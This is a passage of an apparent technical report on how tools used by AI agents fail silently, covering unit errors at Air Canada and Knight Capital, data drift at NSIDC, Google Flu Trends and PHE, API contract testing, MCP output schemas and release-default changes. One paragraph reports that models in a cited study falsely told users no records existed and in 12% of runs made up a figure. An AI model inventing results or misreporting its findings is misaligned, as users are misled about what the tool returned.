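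The check in Ottawa looked more independent but repeated the error. Technicians measured the tanks again and found 11,430 litres, and another fueller supplied a factor of 1.78. This factor was also in pounds per litre, because the fuel suppliers at both airports followed the same convention. The result was about 20,300, close to what the crew expected after the short first flight.

The crew could have found the correct factor in their flight operations manual, which gave a specific gravity of 0.80 for this fuel and a formula for converting to kilograms. They might also have questioned the number they used, because specific gravity is density relative to water, so a fuel lighter than water must have a value below 1. One technician in Montreal suspected that the result needed to be roughly halved, but he ran out of paper and left the calculation to the others. The previous captain had done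 the conversion correctly in Edmonton that morning because he knew from experience that the factor was about 0.8.

No one was clearly responsible for the fuel calculation. On earlier aircraft of this size, a third crew member tracked the fuel, but the 767 flew with only two pilots. Air Canada's flight managers thought maintenance was now responsible, while the head of aircraft maintenance said it was not. The airline had trained neither group to do the calculation.

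Lockwood rejected the popular description of the accident as a metric mix-up. He argued that the confusion arose in converting a metric volume to a metric weight. This is only partly convincing, because he also described the factor of 1.77 as a mixture of metric and imperial units. His broader objection is sound, since the wrong factor would have done no harm if the gauges had been working or the crew had followed the rule against flying without them.

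### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software flooded the market with unintended orders for 45 minutes, and the firm eventually lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the causes in an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

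According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the trouble began with a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to customers' orders. The flag had once activated a function called Power Peg in the program that splits each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2012 the firm reused the flag to mark orders for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange, and wrote new code to replace Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, so the flag still activated Power Peg there.

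Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. When the flag activated the old code in 2012, Power Peg kept sending orders regardless of how many shares it had traded. It produced over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, or about 19,000 per order. The flag was valid on every server, so the eighth server did not reject it. Knight's limit on order prices did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

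Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30 that morning. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that referred to the order-routing program and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced the limit. The account also collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the trades came from.

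Staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Orders carrying the flag kept arriving, so those servers began running Power Peg as well. Rolling back is a common response to a bad software update, but here it restored the flag's old meaning while the rest of the system still used the new one.

The SEC pointed out that a second person checking the installation could have found the missed server. It also criticised the lack of a control comparing the orders leaving the program with those entering it. This comparison works even if nobody knows what the flag means, because the program should never buy more shares for a customer than the customer ordered.

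Knight had received a different kind of warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally kept using weekend test data after the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected the system involved but did not consider more broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The $12 million settlement over the 2012 failure was the SEC's first enforcement action under its rule on brokers' access to the markets (SEC, 2013).

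### Specifications, repeated checks and warnings

NASA and Air Canada both had documents with the right answer, but nobody checked the numbers in use against those documents. Software that attached units to its values could have caught both errors. It would not have helped Knight, whose flag had no unit. Knight had no written procedures for installing code on its order-routing program, so the flag's meaning depended on which version each server was running.

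The Air Canada case is the clearest evidence that the number of checks matters less than whether they share the same mistake. The crew checked their result in Montreal and again in Ottawa, and each agreement made them more confident in a wrong figure. The 0.80 in the manual would have been more useful than repeating the multiplication by 1.77 any number of times, because its source did not share the mistake. The velocity changes calculated on board the Mars orbiter had the same advantage.

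In all three accidents, the warnings reached people who had no clear duty to pursue them. Another alert probably would not have helped much at Knight, where 97 messages had already gone unread. The technician who suspected that the fuel figure needed halving did not pursue his doubt, and the Qwen models in Yang and colleagues' experiments behaved similarly.

### How far the comparison with agents goes

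An agent faces much the same problem as the crew in Montreal when it receives a number whose unit appears only in a description, or nowhere. If it repeats its calculation, or passes the result to a second agent that reads the same description, it can reproduce the error as the captain did.

These accidents, however, differ in timing from a tool that changes during use. The orbiter's thruster file had the wrong units from the start. At Air Canada, the fuellers kept using the same conversion factor when the aircraft changed. The staff there were more like Xu and colleagues' agents, which carried a habit from one version of a service to the next.

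Knight's accident began with a new installation, but it also involved one silent change in the strict sense. Moving the counter in 2005 changed what Power Peg did, and nobody noticed for seven years because the function was not in use. If Knight had saved a test order with its correct result before the move and rerun it afterwards, it would have seen that Power Peg no longer stopped when the order was full.

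The organisations could also investigate in ways that many agent operators cannot. NASA's navigators could question the engineers who supplied the file, and Knight owned the code on all eight servers. Someone whose agent uses an outside company's service usually can't inspect its code and may have nobody to ask.

These mismatches became known because they ended in events nobody could overlook. An agent that puts a wrong average into a report may never cause such an event. The three cases show how a mismatch can survive checks and warnings, but not how many others remain undiscovered.

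## Changes in the data behind a tool

The trouble at Knight Capital began with old code on one server, but a tool can also start returning wrong answers when nobody has changed its code. Most tools that supply information get it from an outside source, such as a sensor, a search log or another organisation's nightly file. If the data from that source changes, the tool still runs the same calculation and puts the result in the same field. Its schema and version number stay the same, and tests that run on stored inputs still pass. In the five cases below, the error in the data has to be judged separately from the conclusions people drew, because some large errors did little harm and some correct figures misled people.

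### A drifting satellite sensor

The US National Snow and Ice Data Center (NSIDC) publishes a daily figure for the extent of Arctic sea ice, calculated from satellite measurements of microwaves. In early January 2009, a sensor on the F15 satellite began to degrade. According to NSIDC's *Satellite sensor errors cause data outage* (2009), the published figure gradually became too low, and by mid-February it was about 500,000 km² below the true extent. It stayed within the range NSIDC expected until 16 February, about six weeks after the fault began. That day the map showed open ocean in places covered by ice, and puzzled readers e-mailed NSIDC.

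At the end of January, the error was still only 50,000 km², which NSIDC considers within the margin for a single day's figure. It then grew by roughly 30,000 km² a day. NSIDC later calculated from a working sensor that the ice spread by an average of 19,000 km² a day in February, so the published total probably stalled or shrank at a time of year when it normally rises. This would not have looked absurd, because the ice really had stopped spreading for part of January.

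NSIDC had used the faulty sensor to report that January pause, which *Ice extent continues to track below normal* (2009) attributed to unusual winds. The conclusion held when NSIDC recalculated the month using an older satellite, F13, because the average changed by less than the sensor's margin of error. The long-term decline in Arctic ice was not in doubt either, since the evidence for it comes from archived data that scientists check for up to a year before release.

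NSIDC measured the drift using AMSR-E, a newer and more accurate sensor on another satellite. But it did not switch its daily figures to AMSR-E, because the new sensor's results differ from the older series by up to 100,000 km² and the switch would have put an artificial step into a 30-year record. Replacing a failing source with a better one can cause a silent change in the same way.

### Search data that depend on the search engine

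Google Flu Trends used people's Google searches to estimate what share of visits to US doctors were for flu-like illness. Its developers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and kept the terms that matched best. The model missed the 2009 flu pandemic, which came outside the usual season. Google revised the model that year and did not change it again until October 2013.

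From August 2011 to September 2013, Google Flu Trends' estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and at one point more than double the CDC's figure. The error made headlines in February 2013, about 18 months after it began, although the CDC's own figures were typically available within two weeks.

Changes to Google's search page are a likely cause of the model's overestimates. In June 2011, Google reported that it had started suggesting additional searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever". Both features could increase flu-related searches even if no more people fell ill. Searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors. Alarming news coverage may have contributed in the winter of 2012–13, but it cannot explain two years of overestimates. The evidence remains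 circumstantial, partly because Google never published the model's 45 search terms.

The model also had a persistent flaw. With so many candidate terms and so few data points, some terms were bound to match by chance or because they peak in winter. The developers had to remove searches about high-school basketball by hand.

Search data can still be useful for tracking flu. A simple projection from older CDC figures had an average error about a third smaller than that of Google Flu Trends, but combining the two gave an error about half that of Google Flu Trends. In *Twitter*, a reply to a published comment, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) also wrote that the model's problems are not inherent in research with big datasets.

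In September 2025, another change to Google's search page altered the statistics that website owners rely on. Until then, anyone could add "num=100" to the address of a search to see 100 results on one page instead of 10. *Google Removes &num=100 Parameter* (Gargula, 2025) dates the removal of this setting to 12–14 September. The counts in Google's Search Console, which shows owners how often their sites appear in search results, then dropped suddenly. Gargula examined 319 sites and found that 87.7% had fewer appearances and 77.6% appeared for fewer distinct search terms, according to Search Engine Land's *77% of sites lost keyword visibility after Google removed num=100*.

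The search specialist Brodie Clark spotted the change within days because appearances on desktop computers fell while the average position in the results improved, an odd combination. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Reporting Change Since 100 Results Broke*, the leading theory is that rank-tracking programs had been loading pages of 100 results and could no longer do so. Search Console would have counted those page loads as appearances, even for sites far down the list.

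Suppose a site is shown to people 100 times in third place and to tracking programs 50 times in 80th place. Its average position is (100 × 3 + 50 × 80) ÷ 150, or about 29. Without the programs, its average position is 3 and it appears a third less often, although just as many people see it.

Google did not confirm the theory. *Google Kinda Comments On Search Console Impressions Dip* (2025) reports that the company told Search Engine Roundtable only that the setting was "not something that we formally support". If the theory is right, the old figures were inflated, and an operator who used them as a baseline would wrongly conclude that the new figures were faulty. Site owners who thought they had lost visitors' attention would also be mistaken, since Gargula found that the change did not affect a site's actual rankings.

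### Cases lost at a row limit

In 2020, Public Health England (PHE) used an automatic process to copy lists of positive COVID-19 tests from commercial laboratories into Excel templates, and from there into the national contact-tracing system. Kelion (2020), in *Excel*, reported that the developers had chosen an old file format that holds about 65,000 rows. Each test result took up several rows, so a template held only about 1,400 cases, and the process left off the rest. The limit had been there from the start, but no cases were lost until infections rose enough to fill a template.

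Public Health England's *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) reports the loss of 15,841 cases between 25 September and 2 October, most of them from the last few days. Staff found the fault in the loading process on the night of 2 October, about a week after the first losses. The patients had received their results as normal, but contact tracers did not know about the cases.

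The extent of the harm is disputed. *Does Contact Tracing Work?* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2020) compared parts of England that happened to have many delayed cases with parts that had few. Infections and deaths later rose much more in the first group. The paper estimated that the error led to more than 125,000 extra infections and 1,500 deaths. PHE called the estimates "misleading", according to City A.M.'s *Excel glitch “propelled England to a different stage of the pandemic”*.

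*Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event that resulted in...* (Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues, 2023) followed the affected patients and their contacts through health records. Tracing typically took six days for the delayed cases and three for others. The researchers expected the most harm among people who had met an infected contact. Outside the household, 7.9% of these people caught the virus in the delayed group and 5.9% in the comparison group. Hospital admissions and deaths did not differ significantly.

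The second study has more direct evidence, but it cannot rule out serious harm. It covers only contacts whom patients reported, and only three people in the group at greatest risk died within 28 days of a positive test, too few for a useful comparison. Several of its authors worked for PHE's successor. The regional comparison includes unreported contacts, but some of the outbreaks it attributes to the spreadsheet may already have been growing. The two studies reach very different findings on the consequences, even though their counts of lost cases differ by only 20.

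### New labels on old data

On 5 March 2025, the US Department of Veterans Affairs renamed a column from "gender" to "sex" in a dataset on veterans' health care that it had not modified since 2022. Freilich and Kesselheim found the dataset's change log still empty on 1 May, as they report in *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government* (2025), a letter to *The Lancet* reproduced in beSpacific's *Government health datasets were altered without documentation* (2025). They took 232 health datasets that federal agencies had modified between late January and late March and compared each with an older copy in the Internet Archive. The agencies had substantially changed the wording of 114, replacing "gender" with "sex" in 106 of them. They had disclosed the change in only 15 of the 114.

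Renaming a column leaves its values unchanged but changes how readers interpret them. If a survey asked about gender, a column headed "sex" misdescribes the answers. Freilich told The Journalist's Resource, in *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows* (2025), that someone relying on the heading would get a wrong answer. A conventional program that requests the "gender" column by name would probably stop with an error after the change, but a language model that reads the headings each time may accept the new one.

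The researchers compared only words, so the study does not show that agencies falsified their numbers. In 28 datasets, the change removed an inconsistency, because the old version had used both terms for the same data. The 49% share of altered datasets covers only those that agencies had recently modified and that had an archived copy, so it is weak evidence about federal health data as a whole.

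Some agencies later reversed their changes. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do We Track Terminations of Federal Data?* reports that the gender identity fields of the Household Pulse Survey disappeared but were back in the historical data by May 2026. Two copies of the same past survey can therefore differ depending on when they were downloaded. The article also reports that the widely quoted figure of 3,000 removed datasets generally comes from a counter on the government's data catalogue, which also swings by thousands when agencies reorganise their websites. By a stricter definition, the government had ended 28 data products by July 2026, while hundreds of continuing datasets had lost variables.

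### Losses between the database and the agent

Even when a database is sound, its information may not reach the agent intact. It usually passes through the database's API and then a wrapper, which is code that turns the API into a tool the agent can call. Singh and colleagues looked for such losses in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents. They used a language model to find likely faults in the documentation and code, then checked 198 test cases on 15 databases by hand and confirmed 91 silent failures. They attributed 52 to the API and 25 to the wrapper.

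| Where the loss occurred | Example | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Database | ChIP-Atlas files a chemically modified form of the protein SMAD3 under the plain name | It cannot tell the two forms apart |
| API | Expression Atlas gives a gene's activity without the unit | It has to guess the unit |
| Wrapper | The BV-BRC wrapper drops scores for how complete and uncontaminated a genome is | A poor genome looks as good as a sound one |
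| Agent | The agent takes a ChIP-Atlas score of 500 for a plain count | It misses that the score is −10 × log₁₀(q), so that 500 means q = 10⁻⁵⁰, an extremely strong statistical result |

Other failures came from limits on what a search returned. The tool for EMDB, an archive of more than 61,000 molecular structures, returned at most 1,000 records per search. For trials without posted results, the ClinicalTrials.gov tool returned an empty list of outcomes and omitted the website's "No Results Posted" notice, so an agent could not tell these trials from failed lookups.

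The researchers tested only suspected faults, so the 91 failures in 198 tests are not a failure rate. The division between layers is also approximate. For example, the wrapper for the CryoET Data Portal leaves out a field, but the researchers list this as a mistake by the agent.

Nearly all of these faults are constant, but some would also hide a later change. The API of InterPro, a database of protein families, does not specify whether version 5 or version 6 of its analysis software produced a match. If InterPro switched versions, the matches could change and nothing in the API's response would explain why.

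### A record for each source

An operator usually cannot inspect the sensors and files behind a tool, but can record what is known about each source before relying on it. Six entries in that record cover the kinds of change described above. The example uses NSIDC's daily ice figures as of the end of February 2009.

| Entry | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Who or what produces the data, and any earlier source | Microwave sensor on satellite F13, which replaced F15 that month |
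| Definition | What a value means, its unit, and what it includes | Extent of Arctic sea ice in km² |
| Coverage | Places, dates and groups included, size limits, and treatment of gaps | Whole Arctic, daily; gaps filled from the day before and the day after |
| Last update | Date of the newest data and the expected interval | Date of the latest daily value; expected every day |
| Revision policy | Which values may still change, and where the publisher announces it | Daily values are provisional; checked data follow after about a year |
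| Fingerprint | A code computed from past data that should no longer change | Code for the checked values up to 2007 |

An entry that the operator cannot fill in is a reason to ask the supplier. To complete the coverage entry for the case files, a PHE analyst would have needed to know how many cases a file could hold. For Search Console, the definition should specify whether a result shown to a program counts.

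To make the fingerprint, the operator downloads a part of the data that the publisher treats as final and saves it with the rows in a fixed order and the numbers in a fixed format. The file should include column headings and units, but not details that change with each download, such as the time. A hash function such as SHA-256 then turns the file into a short code. Any change to the file, such as renaming a heading from "gender" to "sex" or altering a single character, gives a different code, so the operator can repeat these steps each month and compare the codes.

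A different code shows that something changed, but not what, so the operator also needs to keep the file. Freilich and Kesselheim likewise suggest that researchers save local copies and regularly spot-check against archived versions, according to PsyPost. The revision policy helps explain a mismatch. For example, when NSIDC switched back to the F13 satellite, its figure for the smallest ice extent of September 2008 rose from 4.52 to 4.54 million km², a legitimate correction to a provisional value.

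A fingerprint would have caught only one of the five cases, the relabelled datasets. The other four affected new data but left already published data unchanged, so detecting them requires statistical alarms or a second source, and then a way to distinguish a change in the measurement from a real change in what is being measured.

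## Writing down and testing what a tool promises

Besides recording the sources of a tool's data, an operator can write down what the tool must do with a request, in a form that a program can test. Bertrand Meyer developed this idea for ordinary program code. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) proposes building software from components with carefully designed contracts. A contract pairs a precondition, which the caller must meet, with a postcondition, which the component must then meet.

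Trinity College Dublin's *Design by Contract* uses the example of a square-root routine. The precondition is that the input x is at least 0, and the postcondition is that the result multiplied by itself equals x. A caller who sends −4 has broken the contract. If the caller sends 9 and gets 3.1, the routine has broken it, because 3.1 × 3.1 is 9.61. (Computers round their results, so a real check allows a tiny difference.)

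A correct routine always passes this check, but it may break a rule learned from past results. The weather tool is harder to test. Its postcondition is that the number it returns is the current temperature in Celsius, and no program can confirm that from the number alone.

### Expectations that the user writes and the provider runs

A provider often doesn't know which parts of its service people rely on. *Consumer-Driven Contracts* (Robinson, 2006) describes a product-search service with two users, a marketing program and a reseller's website. Both read the catalogue number, name and price, and the marketing program also reads the manufacturer. Neither reads the field that shows whether a product is in stock, although filling it takes the provider a lot of work. Robinson proposes that each user record only what it relies on and that the provider run these expectations as tests. The provider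 then learns that it can drop the stock field but not the price.

Pact is a testing framework built on this idea. Vaz (2026), in *Practice what you Pact*, describes how the software company SmartBear used it for an MCP server that turns agents' tool calls into requests to PactFlow, SmartBear's service for managing such tests. One tool lets an agent ask whether a version of a program is ready for release. Its test works as follows:

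1. A developer describes a starting state (version 1.0.0 of "ServiceA" exists), a request (can this version go into production?) and the least that the reply must contain, including a true-or-false field called "deployable".
2. Pact starts a stand-in for PactFlow, and the MCP server's code sends its request there. If the request matches the description, the stand-in returns a sample reply, and the test checks that the code reads it correctly.
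3. Pact writes the request and the expected reply to a file, which the build system uploads with an identifier for this version of the code.
4. On the provider's side, Pact loads data that create the starting state and sends the recorded request to the real PactFlow code. The provider passes if its reply contains at least what the file requires.
5. Before SmartBear releases the MCP server, a script checks whether it is compatible with the version of PactFlow now in production. The script waits up to five minutes for missing results and blocks the release if the two are incompatible.

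The provider can test its service against the same expectations before releases. The British government's developer guide *Pact Testing* tells developers who change one of the government's services to expect its build to fail at this test, because the test still uses the consumer's existing expectations.

Most of SmartBear's checks concern the type of a value. The test accepts either true or false for "deployable", so it would still pass if PactFlow began to return "true" for versions that had failed. Vaz chose this approach because a test that requires exact values raises false alarms when the provider returns different but valid data. Pact's documentation also recommends tests that don't depend on specific data.

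An exact expected value is worth the trouble for a unit or a code, however, and a test can require one because it sets the starting state. A test of the weather tool could load a reading of 22.5 °C for Oslo and require the answer 22.5. A correct tool would always pass, while one that had switched to Fahrenheit would return 72.5 and fail. This tests only the tool's own code. If the weather station began sending Fahrenheit, the test would still pass because it supplies its own reading.

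Pact lets a provider change any behaviour that no current user's tests cover. This creates a further gap for agents, because a language model may pick an argument that nobody thought to test, whereas a conventional program sends the same few kinds of request every day. The operator therefore has to either test everything the harness allows the agent to send or restrict what the agent can send.

### What an output schema checks

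Under the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, a server that publishes an output schema must return structured results that conform to it, and clients should check that they do. The schema for the specification's weather tool, which accepts any number as a temperature, also requires a numerical humidity and a description of the conditions in text. A validator would treat possible replies as follows:

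| Temperature | Conditions | Humidity | Valid? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 | Partly cloudy | 65 | Yes | Correct reply, in Celsius |
| 72.5 | Partly cloudy | 65 | Yes | Fahrenheit, but still a number |
| 22.5 | Partly cloudy | 0.65 | Yes | Fraction instead of a percentage, but still a number |
| "72.5 °F" | Partly cloudy | 65 | No | Text instead of a number |
| 22.5 | Partly cloudy | none | No | Required field missing |

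A reply of 72.5 with an extra field "unit: fahrenheit" would also pass, because this schema allows additional fields. The validator would ignore that field, the only evidence that the unit had changed, although a model might read it.

An operator could tighten the schema by limiting the temperature to between −90 and 60, which covers every temperature recorded in Celsius at the Earth's surface. This would catch 72.5. But a Fahrenheit reading exceeds 60 only when the real temperature is above about 15.6 °C, so a switch to Fahrenheit during an Oslo winter might go unnoticed until spring.

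The Model Context Protocol project has extended output schemas from objects to any kind of data, including lists and single values. But a schema applies only to the result, so it can't show whether the result answers the agent's question. The schema language also has no rule for comparing two fields, such as a day's high and low.

Many servers return nothing a schema can check. The survey *Structured Content vs Content* examined the code of 22 popular MCP servers and found that 18 returned only plain content, with no structured result. Publishing a schema doesn't guarantee structured results either. In a post on Apple's developer forum, *Xcode 26.3 MCP server output missing `structredContent`*, a user reports a tool that had an output schema but returned no structured content.

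### SilentProbe and rules that no machine can check

Schemas for a caller's arguments are often just as loose. Li and colleagues examined 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API documents. Only 7.5% had a list of permitted values, and only 15.2% had any rule that a machine could check, such as a list, a format or a numerical limit. In 40.1% of the documents, the prose included at least one rule that was missing from the schema.

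To find out what services do when a caller breaks such a rule, Li and colleagues compared three calls that differ in one argument. The people-search service that ignored a badly written company size shows how this works:

| Call | Company size | People found |
|---|---|---|
| A, valid value | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| B, altered value | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| C, argument left out | none | 160,884 |

SilentProbe compares the number of results and a fingerprint of the first five. If B matches A, the service interpreted the altered value correctly. If B matches C, as here, the service ignored it. If B is empty and A is not, the service searched for a term it doesn't use, as when a search for "vice_president" instead of "vp" returned no one. Otherwise, the service gave the value a different meaning. SilentProbe counts an error message as an honest failure.

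Li and colleagues made call C twice because live data can change between calls. One query returned 3,216,043 results and then 3,216,042. They also excluded 42 of the 135 parameters they tried because A matched C, so even a valid value had no visible effect. Some of those services may always ignore the argument, so the method probably underestimates silent failures.

Violations of machine-checkable rules all produced an honest error, but the contrast with rules stated only in prose needs careful interpretation. The researchers reached the vendors through Monid, a company that offers many vendors' services through one interface, and Monid's own validator raised 110 of the 111 errors before the request reached a vendor. The result shows that a validator can enforce machine-readable rules, but it gives little evidence of how the vendors themselves would have handled those 111 requests.

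The researchers disclose that they are affiliated with Monid, a company that could benefit from a finding that favours a validator between agents and vendors. Their survey of public API documents doesn't depend on Monid, and they released an identifier for every call so that others can check the results. The live tests covered only read-only services that cost no more than two cents a call.

Li and colleagues also gave the services to twelve models. The description of the filter for a person's department gave only one example, "executive". In all 88 attempts, the models chose a term the service didn't use, and the search came back empty. After the researchers listed the permitted terms in the schema, this happened in none of 89 attempts. For two other filters, the prose description already listed every term, and the models failed in only 9 of 178 attempts. A complete list in prose is therefore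 enough for most calls, but the harness can reject the remaining mistakes only if the list is in the schema.

The models recovered poorly from empty results. In 94 runs that ended with an empty result, they tried another value 11 times and never found the right one. In 41% of the runs, they told the user that no such records existed, and in 12% they made up a figure.

The researchers changed only the definition that the models saw, not the service, so an operator who knows the permitted terms can do the same without the vendor's help. Li and colleagues had to discover those terms by trial and error. If the vendor later renames a term, the operator's list of terms will cause failures, so it needs regular testing too.

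The three-call comparison misses one kind of error altogether. A car-search service described its condition filter as "used or new" but also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When users asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models chose "used" in all 23 cases. The service processed the request and returned 21 plausible cars of the wrong kind. Only someone who knew what the user wanted could have noticed the error.

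SilentProbe measured existing faults, but an operator could use its method to look for changes by repeating calls A and C every week with a valid value. If the two results used to differ and now match, the service may have stopped applying the filter. The comparison is informative only if the search returns many records, because a working filter may remove nothing from a short list.

### Defaults that change between releases

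Some releases change what happens when a caller leaves an argument out. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) sent identical calls to nearby releases of several MCP servers and recorded the effects in a test environment.

| Server and releases | Call | Older release | Newer release | Relevant tool definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, 1.3.0 and 1.4.0 | Create a code repository, giving only a name | Public repository | Private repository | Changed |
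| Azure, 2.0.0-beta.31 and beta.32 | Create a cloud resource without a network setting | Public network access on | Public network access off | Changed |
| Reference Git server, 2025.11.25 and 2025.12.18 | Send an argument that Git can mistake for an option | Creates a file | Rejects the call | Identical |
| DBHub, 0.22.2 and 0.22.6 | Change a database in read-only mode | Changes the database | Rejects the call | Identical |

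All four newer releases are safer, so the danger arises when an older release receives a call written for a newer one. An agent may read the new GitHub definition and correctly leave out the privacy field, but the old release may then carry out the call. This can happen when an operator undoes an update, as at Knight Capital, or runs both releases at once. Kim and Kang ran two copies of each GitHub release behind a program that distributed calls at random. Whenever a call based on the new definition reached an old copy, the server requested a public repository.

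The effect of a call depends on the arguments the caller sends and the values the running release fills in for the rest. If the caller sends only a name, one GitHub release acts on (name, public) and the other on (name, private). If the caller also sends "private: true", both act on (name, private), and in Kim and Kang's tests this kept the repository private on both releases. An agent should therefore send every argument whose value matters to the task, even when the current default is right.

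This rule gives no protection on the older Azure releases, which do not read the network setting. It also does not help if the meaning of an explicit value changes, as when priority 1 becomes the lowest priority instead of the highest.

Telling the model to fill in every field would also backfire. When Li and colleagues showed models all twenty parameters of a service, two of them filled in, in every call, a value they could not have known, such as a marker for the next page of results. It is safer for the operator to choose the few arguments that matter, such as privacy, units and date range, and have the harness add them.

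The last two rows of the table show why an operator can't rely on comparing tool definitions. A program that stored each definition and reported any difference would have detected the changes at GitHub and Azure, but the Git and DBHub servers changed their behaviour while the relevant definitions stayed the same. Only a test call or a reading of the code could have revealed those changes in behaviour.

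### When the provider does not take part

SmartBear makes both the MCP server and PactFlow, so it can run both halves of the test, but most operators can't. Pact advises against using the framework when the team on the other side doesn't use it. It also advises against using it for public services, where the provider can't identify its users and outsiders can't load test data. Robinson likewise limits the method to a single organisation or a closed group. Vaz recommends it for any service that depends on an outside API, but a consumer's expectations can't block a faulty release if the provider never tests against them.

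The operator then has to run the tests, and how much they can achieve depends on where the tool runs. An operator who installs the tool, such as a downloaded MCP server, can pin its version and test each new release before switching to it. A service that runs on the vendor's computers may change at any moment, so the operator can only test it on a schedule. With one test a day, a detectable change will go unnoticed for about 12 hours on average. The operator also can't load a known temperature into an outside weather service, so the tests have to use questions with settled answers or compare new answers with stored ones.

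The operator can also examine the source code if it is public. Kim and Kang wrote programs that determine from a server's code how it will handle a particular call, including the defaults it will fill in. The programs worked unmodified on 29 of 32 official releases and referred the other three to a person because the code had a new structure. Someone has to write and review such a program for each tool, which is a lot of work for an operator with dozens of tools.

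The choice of test calls matters more than their number. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied programs that needed repair after documented changes in Python, Node.js and the database program SQLite. In one case, Python's sum function had become more accurate, so its results no longer matched stored totals. Tests with typical inputs accepted 41% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input chosen to exercise the change described in the release notes reduced this to 6.5%, and the tests still rejected only 1% of correct repairs. With up to three inputs that a language model wrote from the release notes, the tests accepted 7.0% of the wrong repairs.

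The extra input helped less in some harder cases. Among wrong repairs built to match the old output on typical inputs, 17% still passed with the extra input. When models wrote whole programs, the extra input reduced the share of wrong ones accepted from 52% to 11% for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71% to 48% for GPT-5.6-luna, which made few mistakes. The study tested repaired programs rather than agents' tools, but the choice of inputs matters for both. To test a new GitHub release, an operator should create a repository without the privacy field, because a typical call that includes it will look the same before and after. If a change is unannounced, the operator has to guess where it might occur. Left-out arguments, boundary values and oversized requests are reasonable places to start, given the silent faults that researchers have found.

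### Alarms about harmless changes

People soon start to ignore a test that alerts them to every difference. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in agents' skills, which are stored instructions for tasks such as deploying a service. A skill may mention a version number because the task requires that version, or only in a comment. If the number becomes outdated, the skill needs repair only in the first case.

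The DriftBench benchmark contains 880 pairs of a skill and a possible change. In 281 pairs the change matters, and 107 of those are real changes from software registries and release notes. The other 599 are controls with no change or a harmless one. Simple probes that checked every address and version in a skill raised a false alarm in 40% of harmless cases and found only 30% of the changes that mattered. If these rates held in practice and 5% of skills had a real problem, only about 4% of the alarms would be correct, which is no better than picking skills at random.

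SkillGuard, the researchers' own system, uses a language model to decide which details the task depends on, then checks only those. It raised no false alarms in the 599 controls, and it found between 24% and 76% of the changes that mattered, depending on the model. In this test, however, SkillGuard only had to decide whether each change affected the skill. It was given a description of the change, with the old and new values, which nobody supplies when a tool changes silently.

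In a second test, closer to ordinary use, SkillGuard examined 49 real skills using only public evidence, such as software registries and whether web addresses still worked. It flagged 14, 12 of which the researchers had independently marked as outdated, and missed 10 others. The researchers later concluded that the other two it flagged were also outdated. Its checks look for moved addresses and superseded versions, so they would miss a tool that changed its unit of measurement but kept the same address and version.

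## Attaching units and meaning to values

A plain number doesn't show its unit, so a tool can switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit without breaking any format rule. One remedy is to attach the unit to the value, so software can compare it with the unit the next step needs. Some programming languages do this within a single program. When a tool sends a value to an agent, it has to include the unit, and the harness or the model has to read it.

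### How a type system carries units

A dimension is a kind of measured quantity, such as length or mass, whose amounts one can sensibly compare. *Incremental units-of-measure verification* (2024) defines a unit as a conventional name for a specific amount of a dimension. Metres and feet are both units of length, so a check of dimensions alone would accept feet in place of metres. It would also accept Fahrenheit in place of Celsius.

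Programming languages sort values into types, such as text and numbers, but Kennedy pointed out in *Dimension Types* that most treat all numbers as dimensionless. He designed a type system that includes units, and Microsoft later built the idea into its language F#, where a programmer writes three metres as 3.0<m>. The compiler, which translates the program before it runs, allows values to be added or compared only if they have the same unit. It adds the exponents of the units when two values are multiplied and subtracts them when one is divided by the other.

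The rules are easy to follow if each unit is written as a list of exponents for metres, feet and seconds. A metre is (1, 0, 0), a foot is (0, 1, 0) and a metre per second is (1, 0, −1).

| Calculation | Units | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m + 2 ft | (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) differ | Rejected |
| 5 m/s × 4 s | (1, 0, −1) + (0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0) | 20 m |
| 2 ft × 0.3048 m/ft | (0, 1, 0) + (1, −1, 0) = (1, 0, 0) | 0.6096 m |
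| 3 m + 0.6096 m | Both are (1, 0, 0) | 3.6096 m |

The programmer has to supply the conversion factor. The blog post *Types for units of measure* objects to this design because millimetres and feet are both lengths, so it should be possible to add them. Automatic conversion would be just as safe if both units were right, but refusing to add different units draws attention to an unexpected one.

F# can also infer units that the programmer left out. F#'s *Units of measure* gives the example of a function that adds the squares of x and y. If x has unit u and y has unit v, their squares have units u² and v². Adding them requires u² = v², so every exponent in u must equal the matching exponent in v. The compiler therefore infers that x and y share a unit and that the result has that unit squared.

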